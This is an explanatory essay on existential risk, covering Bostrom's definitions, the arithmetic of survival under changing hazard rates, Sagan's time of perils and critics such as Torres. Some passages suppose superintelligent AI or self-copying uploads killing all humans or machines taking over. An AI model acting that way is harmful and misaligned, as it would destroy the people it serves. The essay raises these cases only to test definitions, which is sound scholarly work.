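# Existential risk, existential catastrophe and whether the risk changes over time

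## Risk, catastrophe and what it means for risk to change over time

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's future prematurely or permanently destroys most of its value. Human extinction is the clearest example. Others would leave people alive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. "Humanity" in this literature means Earth-originating intelligent life, so it includes descendants who are no longer *Homo sapiens*. The most common definition comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), and philosophers have argued over its wording since.

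Writers disagree about how large the risk is today and about whether the chance of catastrophe per century rises, falls or stays level as technology develops. The direction matters a great deal over long periods. Even a 1% risk per century, if it stayed constant, would leave humanity with only about a 37% chance of getting through the next ten thousand years.

### An event and its chance

People often use "existential risk" for the catastrophe as well as for its probability. Convergence Analysis, a group that works on existential risk, gives an example in its guide to the vocabulary. Millett and Snyder-Beattie modelled pandemics arising from a certain kind of research and gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues found the phrase ambiguous. It could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction, or that one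 in ten thousand would carry some risk of extinction. They thought the second reading implausible, since any global pandemic carries at least a small risk of extinction.

The risk of an existential catastrophe can be high even if the catastrophe never happens. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, states that no existential catastrophe has ever occurred and reports typical estimates of 10–20% for the risk this century. These claims are consistent, because even those estimates imply an 80–90% chance that the century passes without a catastrophe.

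Existential risk is usually compared to Russian roulette. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity does not survive the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The cosmologist Martin Rees had already remarked in 2003 that these are the odds of Russian roulette. A player who survives one pull of the trigger has not shown that the gun was empty. A catastrophe would not prove that the risk had been high either, because one-in-a-thousand events sometimes happen.

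Disputes about the size of the risk will therefore take a long time to settle from experience. The probability of a century without an existential catastrophe is 83% if Ord's figure is right, and 99.9% if the true risk is one in a thousand. Someone who began undecided between the two figures would favour the lower one only slightly after a century without a catastrophe.

### Sagan's time of perils

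The astronomer Carl Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, gave the name "time of perils" to a temporary phase of danger on this scale. He imagines the same history unfolding on many worlds. Life forms, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers that nature follows laws, which it can use both to save and to take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

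Sagan places this phase on Earth in the few centuries around the reader's own time. For the first time, a species can use the same technology both to wipe itself out and to travel to other worlds. He calculates that a visitor arriving on Earth at a random moment would have less than one chance in 10 million of landing in this phase.

Sagan was partly answering the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III, who had estimated humanity's remaining lifespan from its age alone. Gott assumed that people alive today probably do not live very near the beginning or the end of their species. He inferred that humans will last at least another 12 years and at most about 8 million, with 97.5% confidence in each limit. Sagan thought the present was too unusual for that assumption to hold. He considered humanity's short-term prospects worse than Gott's calculation implies, and its long-term prospects better if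 it survives the short term.

Later writers call this combination of high danger now and much lower danger afterwards the time of perils hypothesis. Sagan gave no figures for either level of danger, and he admitted that he could not predict whether the new weapons would hasten extinction by more than spaceflight would delay it.

### Three ways in which a risk can change

The claim that existential risk is falling could be about the evidence, the world, or how much danger lies ahead, and it can be true in one of these senses but false in another.

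Risk can change when only the evidence changes. Bostrom understands probability here as the credence, or degree of belief, that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence currently available. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe, in the sense that matters for decisions, for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives inside. Looking inside would remove that risk, even though the cave was empty all along. Bostrom says in a note that probability in this sense is indexed to time.

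Bostrom also gives a historical example. Before the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, Robert Oppenheimer ordered a study of whether a nuclear detonation would start a self-propagating chain reaction in the Earth's atmosphere. The laws of physics already determined the answer, so the study could change only how worried it was reasonable to be. Bostrom allows that earlier generations may likewise have been reasonable to fear comets and plagues, given how little they knew.

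The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A change in this rate is a change in the world. The condition that no catastrophe has happened yet matters, as the revolver example shows. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the hazard is 1 in 6 each time. If she spins it only once, at the start, the hazard rises with every pull she survives, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 5, then 1 in 4, and so on until death is certain at the last chamber.

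Credence can change decades after the hazard does. One example comes from Sagan's list of self-made dangers. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1974 scientists discovered that these gases attack the ozone layer, and fifteen years later a worldwide ban on their production was going into effect. Whether or not ozone loss could ever have ended humanity, the hazard grew for some four decades while hardly anyone's credence changed. Credence then jumped in 1974, though the hazard was much the same as the year before.

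The total risk still ahead can fall even if the risk per century and the evidence about it stay the same. Suppose humanity knows that it faces ten centuries with a 1 in 6 risk of catastrophe in each, followed by perfect safety. At the start, the chance of a catastrophe is about 84%. After five centuries without one, it is about 60%, because only five dangerous centuries remain. If the 1 in 6 risk continued in every century forever, the total risk ahead would not fall, because there would always be endless dangerous centuries left.

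These changes can be hard to separate in practice. Suppose an observer knows that the hazard rate is constant but not what it is, and gives even odds to 0.1% and 0.001% a year. She should expect a risk of about 0.05% for the coming year. After a thousand safe years, she should favour the lower rate by nearly three to one, and her expected risk for the next year should fall to about 0.028%, even though the true rate has not changed.

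Her uncertainty also greatly raises her estimate of humanity's long-run chance of survival. If she averaged the two rates and treated the average as known, she would give humanity a 0.6% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If she treats both rates as possible, the chance is about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is the low one. Bostrom notes, in discussing natural hazards, that a clean record may be somewhat weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because nobody is left to observe a failure to survive.

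### The arithmetic of survival

Let $r_1$ be the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first century, $r_2$ the chance in the second century if the first was safe, and so on. The probability of surviving $n$ centuries is the product

$$S_n = (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)\cdots(1 - r_n).$$

The multiplication is valid even if events in one century affect the danger in the next, because each century's risk is already conditional on humanity having got that far.

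The simplest assumption is that the annual risk is constant. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction every year. It used this figure in its discount rate, the rate at which an economic calculation reduces the weight of future benefits, because there may be nobody alive to enjoy them. Bostrom points out that 0.1% a year is equivalent to about 9.5% over a century. Over 10,000 years, roughly the time since agriculture began, the same rate leaves about a one in 22,000 chance of survival. The assumption covers only extinction, so the rate for all existential catastrophes would have to be at least as high.

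A constant risk of 1 in 6 per century leaves humanity with about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. If the risk instead starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century, to 1 in 12, 1 in 24 and so on, humanity has about a 70% chance of surviving for ever. The first century then accounts for more than half of the total risk, and the centuries after the tenth add very little.

The decline can be much more gradual than that. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the essay *What is existential security*, Ord compares two futures in which existential risk starts at 1% per century. If the risk stays at 1%, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average, which Ord puts at 5% of the time it has survived so far. If the risk falls by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity has about a 90.5% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

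### Why falling risk may not be enough

From these examples it would be natural to conclude that a steady decline guarantees some chance of lasting for ever. It does not. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on downwards. Every century is safer than the one before, and the risk eventually drops below any level one cares to name. The survival probability is

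$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\cdots\times\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the probability of surviving every century so far is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of surviving nine centuries is 1 in 10, the chance of surviving ninety-nine is 1 in 100, and the probability keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are squared, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the survival probability falls towards one half but never below it.

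| Risk per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 9.5% (0.1% a year) | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Constant 1 in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 in 6, halving each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last two rows differ from the others in the sum of their risks. The sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, whereas the sum of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never exceeds about 0.645. In general, indefinite survival has a positive probability if and only if the risks of all future centuries have a finite sum and no single century brings certain destruction.

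The proof uses the fact that $1 - r$ is at most $e^{-r}$ for any risk $r$, so the probability of surviving $n$ centuries is at most $e$ raised to minus the sum of their risks. If that sum grows without limit, the survival probability goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks from some century onwards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in any of those later centuries cannot exceed that sum, so if humanity gets that far, it has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. It has some chance of getting that far, because only finitely many centuries come before, and each has a risk below one.

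The economists Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the same condition for time that flows continuously. They plot the hazard rate $\delta_t$ against time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. The probability of surviving to date $t$ is then

$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s\,ds},$$

and survival without end is possible only if the whole area is finite. Cumulative risk is not itself a probability, and it can exceed 1. The Stern Review's rate accumulates to 10 over 10,000 years, and $e^{-10}$ is the 0.005% in the table. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only catastrophes of human making, so "survival" in their sense is compatible with a natural catastrophe ending humanity one day.

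David Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, treats the same problem for anything that might persist, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive. He proposes a unit called "years at risk", the number of years at the initial level of risk that would be as dangerous as the entire future. Measured in centuries instead, the schedule that starts at 1 in 6 and halves is equivalent to just under two centuries at 1 in 6, followed by no risk. Ord's slower decline from 1% is equivalent to about ten centuries at 1%. Eubanks also shows that the equivalent period can be arbitrarily long while the total stays finite, so a declining risk may satisfy the condition and still leave a very small chance of long-term survival.

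His hard drives illustrate what the condition requires. Suppose each drive has an even chance of failing in any year, and the owner starts with one copy of a file, adds one more each year and replaces every copy that fails. The file then has about a 29% chance of lasting for ever, because a simultaneous failure of all the drives becomes less likely every year. This depends on the drives failing independently. If there is any fixed yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a giant comet impact, the probability of lasting for ever is zero. Similarly, a civilisation could eliminate nearly all of its dangers and still be certain to succumb eventually to one whose yearly probability stayed constant.

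Trammell and Aschenbrenner connect the condition to Sagan's idea. They argue that if the hazard rate is high today, the only hope for a long future is that the present is a temporary time of perils. The fact that long-term survival would require the hazard rate to fall is no reason to expect that it will. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who complained in 2022 that proponents of the time of perils hypothesis had largely asserted it without strong defence.

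"For ever" is an idealisation, and the requirement is weaker if the future has an end. Ord speaks of a strict "risk budget" for the whole of humanity's future, of which each generation uses part, and he wants the risk to keep falling over the centuries. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk could also fit within such a budget if it were tiny. A rate of 1 in 100 trillion per year, held for a trillion years until the last stars die, would add up to a total risk of only about 1%. Shorter futures allow higher rates, but these are still very low compared with the estimates above. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a constant risk could be no more than about one in ten million per year, roughly a ten-thousandth of the rate in the Stern Review.

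## Bostrom's definitions, 2002 to 2013

Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* and applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, he describes an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction", or with the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

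The new word "premature" excludes the end of all life in the very distant future, when the universe has no usable energy left. Taken literally, the 2002 wording would cover that ending, though Bostrom did not intend it to and says in the same paper that such an ending may be the best humanity can hope for.

The word "desirable" is also new. In 2002 Bostrom mentioned desirability only when he described particular kinds of catastrophe. Potential can include the potential for great harm. For example, a civilisation that permanently lost its capacity for cruelty would have lost some of its potential, but nobody should regret that loss.

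Neither paper defines an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that Bostrom defines only the risk, so readers have to derive a definition of the catastrophe by removing the word "threatens". She thinks this reading matches his intention, and it probably does, since what he calls classes of existential risk are descriptions of outcomes. For some of those outcomes, it is hard to say when the catastrophe would happen.

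### Scope, severity and probability

Bostrom arrived at the concept by sorting risks according to how many people they would affect and how badly. His grid of 2002 has an example in each box:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom uses "terminal" both for fatal outcomes and for those that cripple people irreversibly, such as a life sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a whole people.

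The 2013 grid has more levels of scope and severity. Scope can be personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) or pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. Bostrom adds in a note that one could extend the severity scale to include "hellish" outcomes, for theories on which some lives are much worse than death.

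An outcome's probability does not affect which box it falls into, because Bostrom treats probability as a separate, third dimension. In 2002 he listed the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy Earth's region of space, although he said this seemed impossible according to the best current physics. He left out a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which is much more plausible, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. An existential risk can therefore deserve less attention than a smaller but more probable one. Bostrom claims only that existential risks are more serious than other risks of the same probability.

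The same cause can also lead to outcomes in different boxes. An all-out nuclear war might kill everyone, leave survivors who never rebuild civilisation, or leave survivors who do. Only the first two outcomes would be existential catastrophes. For Bostrom, such a war poses an existential risk as long as nobody can be sure that humanity would survive and recover.

The philosopher Emile Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected that the scope axis mixes space with time, citing a 2008 version of the grid that already had a transgenerational level. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads, whereas "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts. A survivable mutation that a person passes on to descendants is personal at any one time but can last for many generations, and the grid has no box for it. Torres would separate the two dimensions,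 so that an existential risk is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

A few weeks later, Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, added that an imperceptible harm is just a mild kind of endurable harm, and that "permanent" is redundant in describing a harm that already affects every future generation. The objection about space and time is correct, and it applies to the 2013 grid too, but it does little to weaken the concept of existential risk, because the existential box is at the extreme of both dimensions. The redundancy objection is weaker. "Permanent" may add nothing at the top of the grid, but it is useful lower down, for example to distinguish a life sentence from a short prison term.

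### The four classes

All four of the 2013 classes refer to technological maturity, by which Bostrom means that a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the most it could feasibly attain. For example, a mature civilisation could quickly develop self-replicating probes and use them to settle space if it wanted to, even if it never does.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
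|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have achieved, and nobody can put this right | Shriek, and some whimpers |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them permanently | Other whimpers |

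The older names allude to T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends. In 2002 the benchmark was "posthumanity", a society of beings with greatly enhanced minds, bodies and lifespans. Technological maturity depends on what a civilisation can do, so a society could reach it even if all its members chose to remain ordinary humans.

**Human extinction** has the clearest date, which is when the last Earth-originating intelligent being dies. Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe even if another intelligent species evolves on Earth millions of years later, because that species, though also Earth-originating intelligent life, might lack the qualities that made humanity worth preserving.

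Extinction is not a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if humanity has already realised a reasonably large part of its potential. He calls such an ending an "existential success". Reaching technological maturity is not enough by itself. If hostile aliens destroyed humanity a year after it reached maturity, that would still be a catastrophe, because nearly all the value would be lost. Bostrom would classify it as "subsequent ruination" rather than "human extinction".

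**Permanent stagnation** comes in three forms. Humanity could lose much of its present technology and never regain it (unrecovered collapse), stop progressing far below technological maturity (plateauing), or keep collapsing and rebuilding (recurrent collapse).

A collapse is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens only if something has already ruled out recovery. Bostrom suggests that a crucial resource might be gone for good, or that everyone might know how to make a weapon with which a tiny group can bring down civilisation. But if survivors had a fair chance of rebuilding in every century and never managed it, nothing would mark the moment when their misfortune became an existential catastrophe.

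A plateau raises the same problem. If a regime uses surveillance and mind-altering drugs to make its own overthrow impossible, the catastrophe could date from its final consolidation of power. A plateau with no such cause is a catastrophe only if it never ends. People living through it might also mistake it for success, because progress would level off at technological maturity too. They could not tell the two apart without knowing what further technology was feasible.

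Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could continue for very long. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilisation every time, but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle had a one in ten chance of breaking the pattern, the chance of still being in it after fifty cycles would be about 1 in 200. Bostrom concedes in a note that the cycles would eventually end in extinction, without humanity having reached maturity. This also fits his definition of human extinction, so the two classes overlap and differ mainly in how long humanity survives after losing its prospects.

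**Flawed realization** begins when humanity reaches technological maturity. In one form, unconsummated realization, humanity has the technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines that are not conscious have replaced biological intelligence. That world might be enormously rich and productive, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. The catastrophe happens when the flaw can no longer be fixed, even if there is no visible decline.

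In ephemeral realization, humanity does use mature technology well at first, but this is bound not to last. Humanity might split into factions that nobody can reunite, or rival colonists might use up the resources of space in a race to claim them. The catastrophe has already happened while life is still excellent, so people alive at the time might reasonably think they were living in the best period in history.

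Their good fortune would be weak evidence about the long run. Bostrom estimates that a mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. He therefore cares much more about whether those resources go to waste than about how well the first few thousand years go.

In **subsequent ruination**, a new event later destroys prospects that really were good. Bostrom thinks the main danger might be an encounter with hostile outsiders. Ephemeral realization, by contrast, covers decline that was certain from the start. Many real cases would lie between the two. If a newly mature civilisation has a 60% chance of splintering permanently, and it does splinter, Bostrom's definitions do not settle which category it belongs to.

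### Catastrophe and value

Human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive classes. An observer with enough knowledge could identify them without deciding what makes a future good. The other two require a value judgement about how much of the possible value has been lost. Bostrom compares the concept to democracy. A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but nobody can classify some other cases without taking a stand on what matters.

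Some flawed futures would uncontroversially count as existential catastrophes, such as a small population living in misery in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology stands unused. Whether others count depends heavily on the theory of value. In 2002 Bostrom considered the view that a desirable posthuman future must include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later could be an existential catastrophe, because most of those people would have died by then. He left the question open. In 2013 he assumed for simplicity that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and described a delay of several million years as "brief".

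The descriptive classes can also be controversial, because they include outcomes that many people would be content with. For example, a peaceful civilisation of a billion people that lasted a billion years but never went beyond modest technology would count as permanent stagnation. By Bostrom's arithmetic, about $10^{16}$ people would live in it, for a total of roughly $10^{18}$ years of human life. His lower bound on what biological humans could achieve in the accessible universe is $10^{34}$ years, which is ten thousand trillion times as much.

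A reader who thinks this would be a perfectly good future can still accept the classification, because Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One catastrophe might prevent a worse one that was otherwise certain. For example, extinction could be better than an endless tyranny in which everyone suffered, but it would still be an existential catastrophe.

This is a change from 2002, when Bostrom said that if it really were better not to exist, voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. Under the later definition, an optimist and a pessimist about human life can agree on whether a catastrophe has happened, but "catastrophe" can refer to something that was for the best.

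### Torres's objections to the wording

Many people use "existential risk" to mean simply a risk of human extinction. Torres noticed this in 2015, and people still do it. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives Bostrom's 2013 definition but then uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk, since extinction is its subject. Torres argued that the narrow usage fails if *Homo sapiens* gradually evolves into a wiser and kinder species, because our species would be extinct but nothing terrible would have happened. Bostrom's definition doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life continues.

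Among Torres's other complaints about Bostrom's wording was that it left unclear whether intelligent life would have survived if a volcanic winter killed all humans but spared chimpanzees. Bostrom says in the 2013 paper that "intelligent" can mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which chimpanzees are not.

Torres was also troubled by the word "permanent", because it excludes a collapse that cripples civilisation for millions or even billions of years before a recovery. This is less of a problem for the longest collapses, because the Earth may become uninhabitable in about a billion years, which would probably leave no time to recover. Bostrom would accept the exclusion for a collapse of a few million years, since humanity could still realise almost all of its potential afterwards. That reasoning is hard to apply to the people who would live through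 the collapse, and it depends on expecting an astronomically long future.

"Potential" is more difficult. Someone who regards hunting and gathering as the best human life might say humanity would fulfil its potential by giving up advanced technology. Torres thought no facts could settle such a dispute. Bostrom could reply that maturity requires only that technology be available, so a mature civilisation would be free to live simply. He also thinks people who are unsure what is valuable should keep their options open until they understand more. Neither point fully answers someone who thinks powerful technology corrupts the people who have it. If humanity gave up technology permanently, Bostrom would have to call it an existential catastrophe, even if everyone was happier.

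Torres's strongest example is an extinction that Bostrom's definition seems to exclude. Scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, kill every human and then flourish across the cosmos. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled its potential, so this is not an existential catastrophe under the 2002 definition.

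The example exposes an inconsistency in the 2002 paper. Bostrom defines a bang as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, yet his list of bangs includes a badly programmed superintelligence that annihilates humankind, even though the superintelligence would be intelligent and of earthly origin. His 2013 definitions allowed him to classify a machine takeover as flawed realization if the machines were unconscious or much less happy than they could have been. If they lived splendid lives, the outcome would probably not be an existential catastrophe under his definition. Torres did not find that acceptable, though some people will.

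As a tentative remedy, Torres suggested that the group at risk should be our present population "or any future population that we care about". This classifies both the kindly and the murderous successors as intended, because every classification now depends on who "we" are and what we value. That includes the extinction cases that Bostrom can identify without a value judgement.

In the later essay, Torres moved close to Bostrom's position by withdrawing an earlier suggestion that the term should apply only to extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only killing everyone would rule out the rest of history. Torres replied that a permanent global tyranny could rule out a worthwhile future just as completely, and that humanity could not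 learn from either mistake.

Torres later went further and tentatively accepted different definitions of existential risk for different purposes. Defining it as extinction or civilisational collapse would suit communication with the public, while defining it as a significant loss of expected value might suit academic work better. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe the first wave of research on existential risk as resting on a transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview.

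The benchmark of technological maturity gives that description some support. Bostrom argues that people with different values have reason to prevent existential catastrophes. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe loyalty to humanity's shared project of seeking a better society, knowledge and art. Extinction would end that project, but a plateau at a modest level of technology might not, so Adams's view supports some of Bostrom's classes better than others.

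### Atrocities that humanity survives

Beard and Torres take their title from a passage in which Bostrom says that even the worst wars and epidemics of the past, including both world wars, are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In *Calamity Theory*, the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* criticizes this way of sorting disasters for demoting mass violence. Planetary suffering falls into a less serious category if humanity can recover from it, and genocide cannot be an existential risk because it destroys only part of humanity.

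Bostrom anticipates some of this. He writes that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and that a Nazi-style empire lasting only a decade would be extremely horrible. His grid lists genocide as terminal for its victims rather than endurable, and he gives the annihilation of several Native American nations as a historical example. He does not classify genocide as an existential risk because of its scope.

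These replies answer the charge that he treats atrocities as tolerable, but he still ranks them below existential catastrophes. On his most conservative figure of $10^{16}$ future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Someone who accepted that calculation might let a genocide go ahead for a very small gain in safety. The calculation works only if the value of lives adds up, however many there are and whether or not the people already exist. Bostrom adopts this assumption in 2013 as a simplification and does not defend it against rival theories. His definition of existential risk does not require it, so one can agree that a genocide is not an existential catastrophe and still think preventing the genocide should come first.

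## Sustainability as a trajectory: Bostrom's proposal and its critics

People usually call a way of life sustainable if they could keep it up. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom proposes a different standard for humanity as a whole, which is whether its course is likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, even if its present stage cannot last. The two standards can conflict, because a society could stay much as it is for centuries and still be heading for an existential catastrophe.

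### The ideal of a lasting state

In the early 1970s, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues at MIT fed data on population, food, industry, resources and pollution into a computer model of the world. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented their results. They expected that unchanged growth would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, most probably causing a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. They recommended "global equilibrium" instead, in which births match deaths and investment only replaces the capital that wears out.

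A world in equilibrium could still change a great deal. The team compares it to a tank in which the water level stays constant while water flows in and out. Firms could grow or fail, better technology could get more from the same stock of capital, and education, art and basic science could expand indefinitely. A society could also slowly revise its chosen levels of population and capital as technology created new options.

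The team did not think equilibrium would last forever either, although the Club of Rome's summary describes a society that can "live indefinitely on earth". According to the book, no level of population or capital can be maintained forever. A society has to choose how far ahead to look, and the further it looks, the lower those levels must be. The book suggests a horizon of 70 years, the expected lifetime of a well-fed child with proper medical care.

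Adopting stabilising policies later also leaves fewer stable states to choose from, because more resources have been used up by then. In one run of the model, the world adopts these policies in 1975, and in another it waits until 2000. The second run uses about as many resources during the 25-year delay as the first uses in 125 years.

The economist Herman Daly, in *The Economics of the Steady State* (1974), likewise defined a steady-state economy as one with constant stocks of people and physical goods, each at "some chosen, desirable level". The flow of materials through such an economy would be low, so that people and goods lasted a long time. Economic output measured in money could still rise, according to a description of the steady state from the publisher Taylor & Francis. In *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy* (2010), Daly described the goal as keeping a sufficient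 stock of wealth and people "for a long time", again rather than for ever.

The World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future* (1987), usually called the Brundtland report, defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. It describes this as "not a fixed state of harmony" but a process of change. The Commission wanted a new era of growth, and thought incomes per head in developing countries probably had to rise by at least 3% a year to make an impression on absolute poverty. It also wanted the use of minerals and fossil fuels to close off as few future options as possible.

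Bostrom criticises the aim of reaching a state that humanity "could remain in for some time", without naming an opponent. His criticism fits Daly fairly well but hardly applies to the Commission, which had already written about development paths and future options. The Commission differs from Bostrom on which dangers a path has to avoid. A world could meet everyone's needs in every generation while running a 1% risk of extinction per century. If extinction came, no later generation would exist to have unmet needs. The Commission required development not to endanger the natural systems that support life, but its definition gives no way to weigh a small chance of losing the whole future against the needs of people who will exist if all goes well.

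### From moral uncertainty to a safe path

Bostrom's argument for judging the path starts from doubt about values. Humanity may not know what a very good future would be like, or even be able to imagine one yet. He pictures a completely reliable genie who offers to grant any future humanity asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was badly flawed.

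He infers from this that humanity should preserve, and if possible improve, its ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. Suppose there are two rival ideals, each equally likely to be the right one, and the wrong one is worthless. Committing to either today gives a 50% chance of a good future. If a century of study would settle the question, but the century carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, waiting would give a 90% chance. Waiting has this advantage only if the study is likely to succeed and people later act on what they learn.

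Bostrom thinks that to use such options well, humanity needs much more knowledge, better judgement, more powerful technology, more resources and a greater ability to solve global coordination problems. It must also acquire these without corrupting its values. Technology and coordination widen the range of possible futures, knowledge helps people foresee what each would be like, and sound values make them want the better ones.

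The Commission wanted to avoid using up options. Bostrom also wants to create new ones, so an argument from uncertainty leads him to favour more power over nature. The condition about values is the hardest to apply, because people's values will certainly change over a long period of reflection, and it may be difficult to judge by present standards whether a change is an improvement or a corruption.

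The order in which humanity gains technology, coordination and insight also matters. If a technology gave great destructive power to large numbers of individuals before there was any defence or effective coordination, someone would eventually use it. Bostrom's image of drawing technologies from an urn develops this point. More technology, coordination or insight is therefore not always an improvement, and the shortest route to plenty of all three may not be the safest. Bostrom concludes that policies should be judged by the path they put humanity on. He even hopes a good path would give humanity the means to end its existence painlessly, in the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured this, provided humanity was first wise enough not to do so by mistake.

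### The rocket

Bostrom illustrates the conclusion with a rocket. On the launch pad it is in a fairly sustainable state, although wind and weather would eventually destroy it. During its ascent it burns fuel fast and cannot continue that way for long. Once in space, it can coast for a very long time.

Bostrom compares humanity's present position to that of a rocket in mid-air. The crew could make the rocket's state more sustainable, in one sense, by reducing thrust until it just hovers. The fuel would last longer, but the rocket would fall once the tank was empty. Burning fuel faster makes the present state less sustainable, but it can carry the rocket out of Earth's gravity.

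The choice depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose that holding technology at its present level carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in every century, while developing it further carries a 20% risk in the next century and none afterwards. Stopping development gives the better chance of survival for the first 22 centuries and a worse chance after that, so it would look clearly right to someone considering only the next 70 years.

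The answer changes if humanity can reduce the risk of holding still over time. If that risk began at 1% and dropped by a tenth each century, as in Ord's example, humanity would have about a 90.5% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Continuing to advance technology would give an 80% chance, so holding still would be better over every period. The analogy therefore depends on an assumption about how the hazard rate would behave if technology stopped advancing.

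### Could humanity stay where it is?

A hovering rocket burns fuel to stay up, so it crashes when the fuel runs out. Bostrom does not identify anything that civilisation must use up in the same way. Scarce minerals are one candidate, but Daly and the MIT team wanted slow depletion and long-lasting goods to make resources last. The brightening sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but that deadline is too distant to be a reason to hurry.

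Bostrom has a separate argument that humanity will not stay near its present level. He made it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where the long-run possibilities are extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition, and repeated it in 2013. The modern human condition occupies a narrow band between the least technology needed for survival and technological maturity. The longer the period, the less likely humanity is to stay inside the band throughout. If the chance of leaving it, upwards or downwards, were 2% per century, humanity would have about a 13% chance of still being inside after 10,000 years and roughly a one in 600 million chance after 100,000 years.

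For the same reason, he considers endless cycles of collapse and recovery improbable. He also argues, more speculatively, that if many cycles were common, it would be surprising for people alive today to find themselves in the first.

The argument from the narrow band is persuasive if the chance of leaving the band has some fixed minimum. It fails if that chance can shrink quickly enough, as it might under the surveillance regime Bostrom imagines, which nobody can overthrow. The argument also doesn't distinguish between leaving upwards and leaving downwards, and being unable to stay would be good if nearly all departures were upwards and safe.

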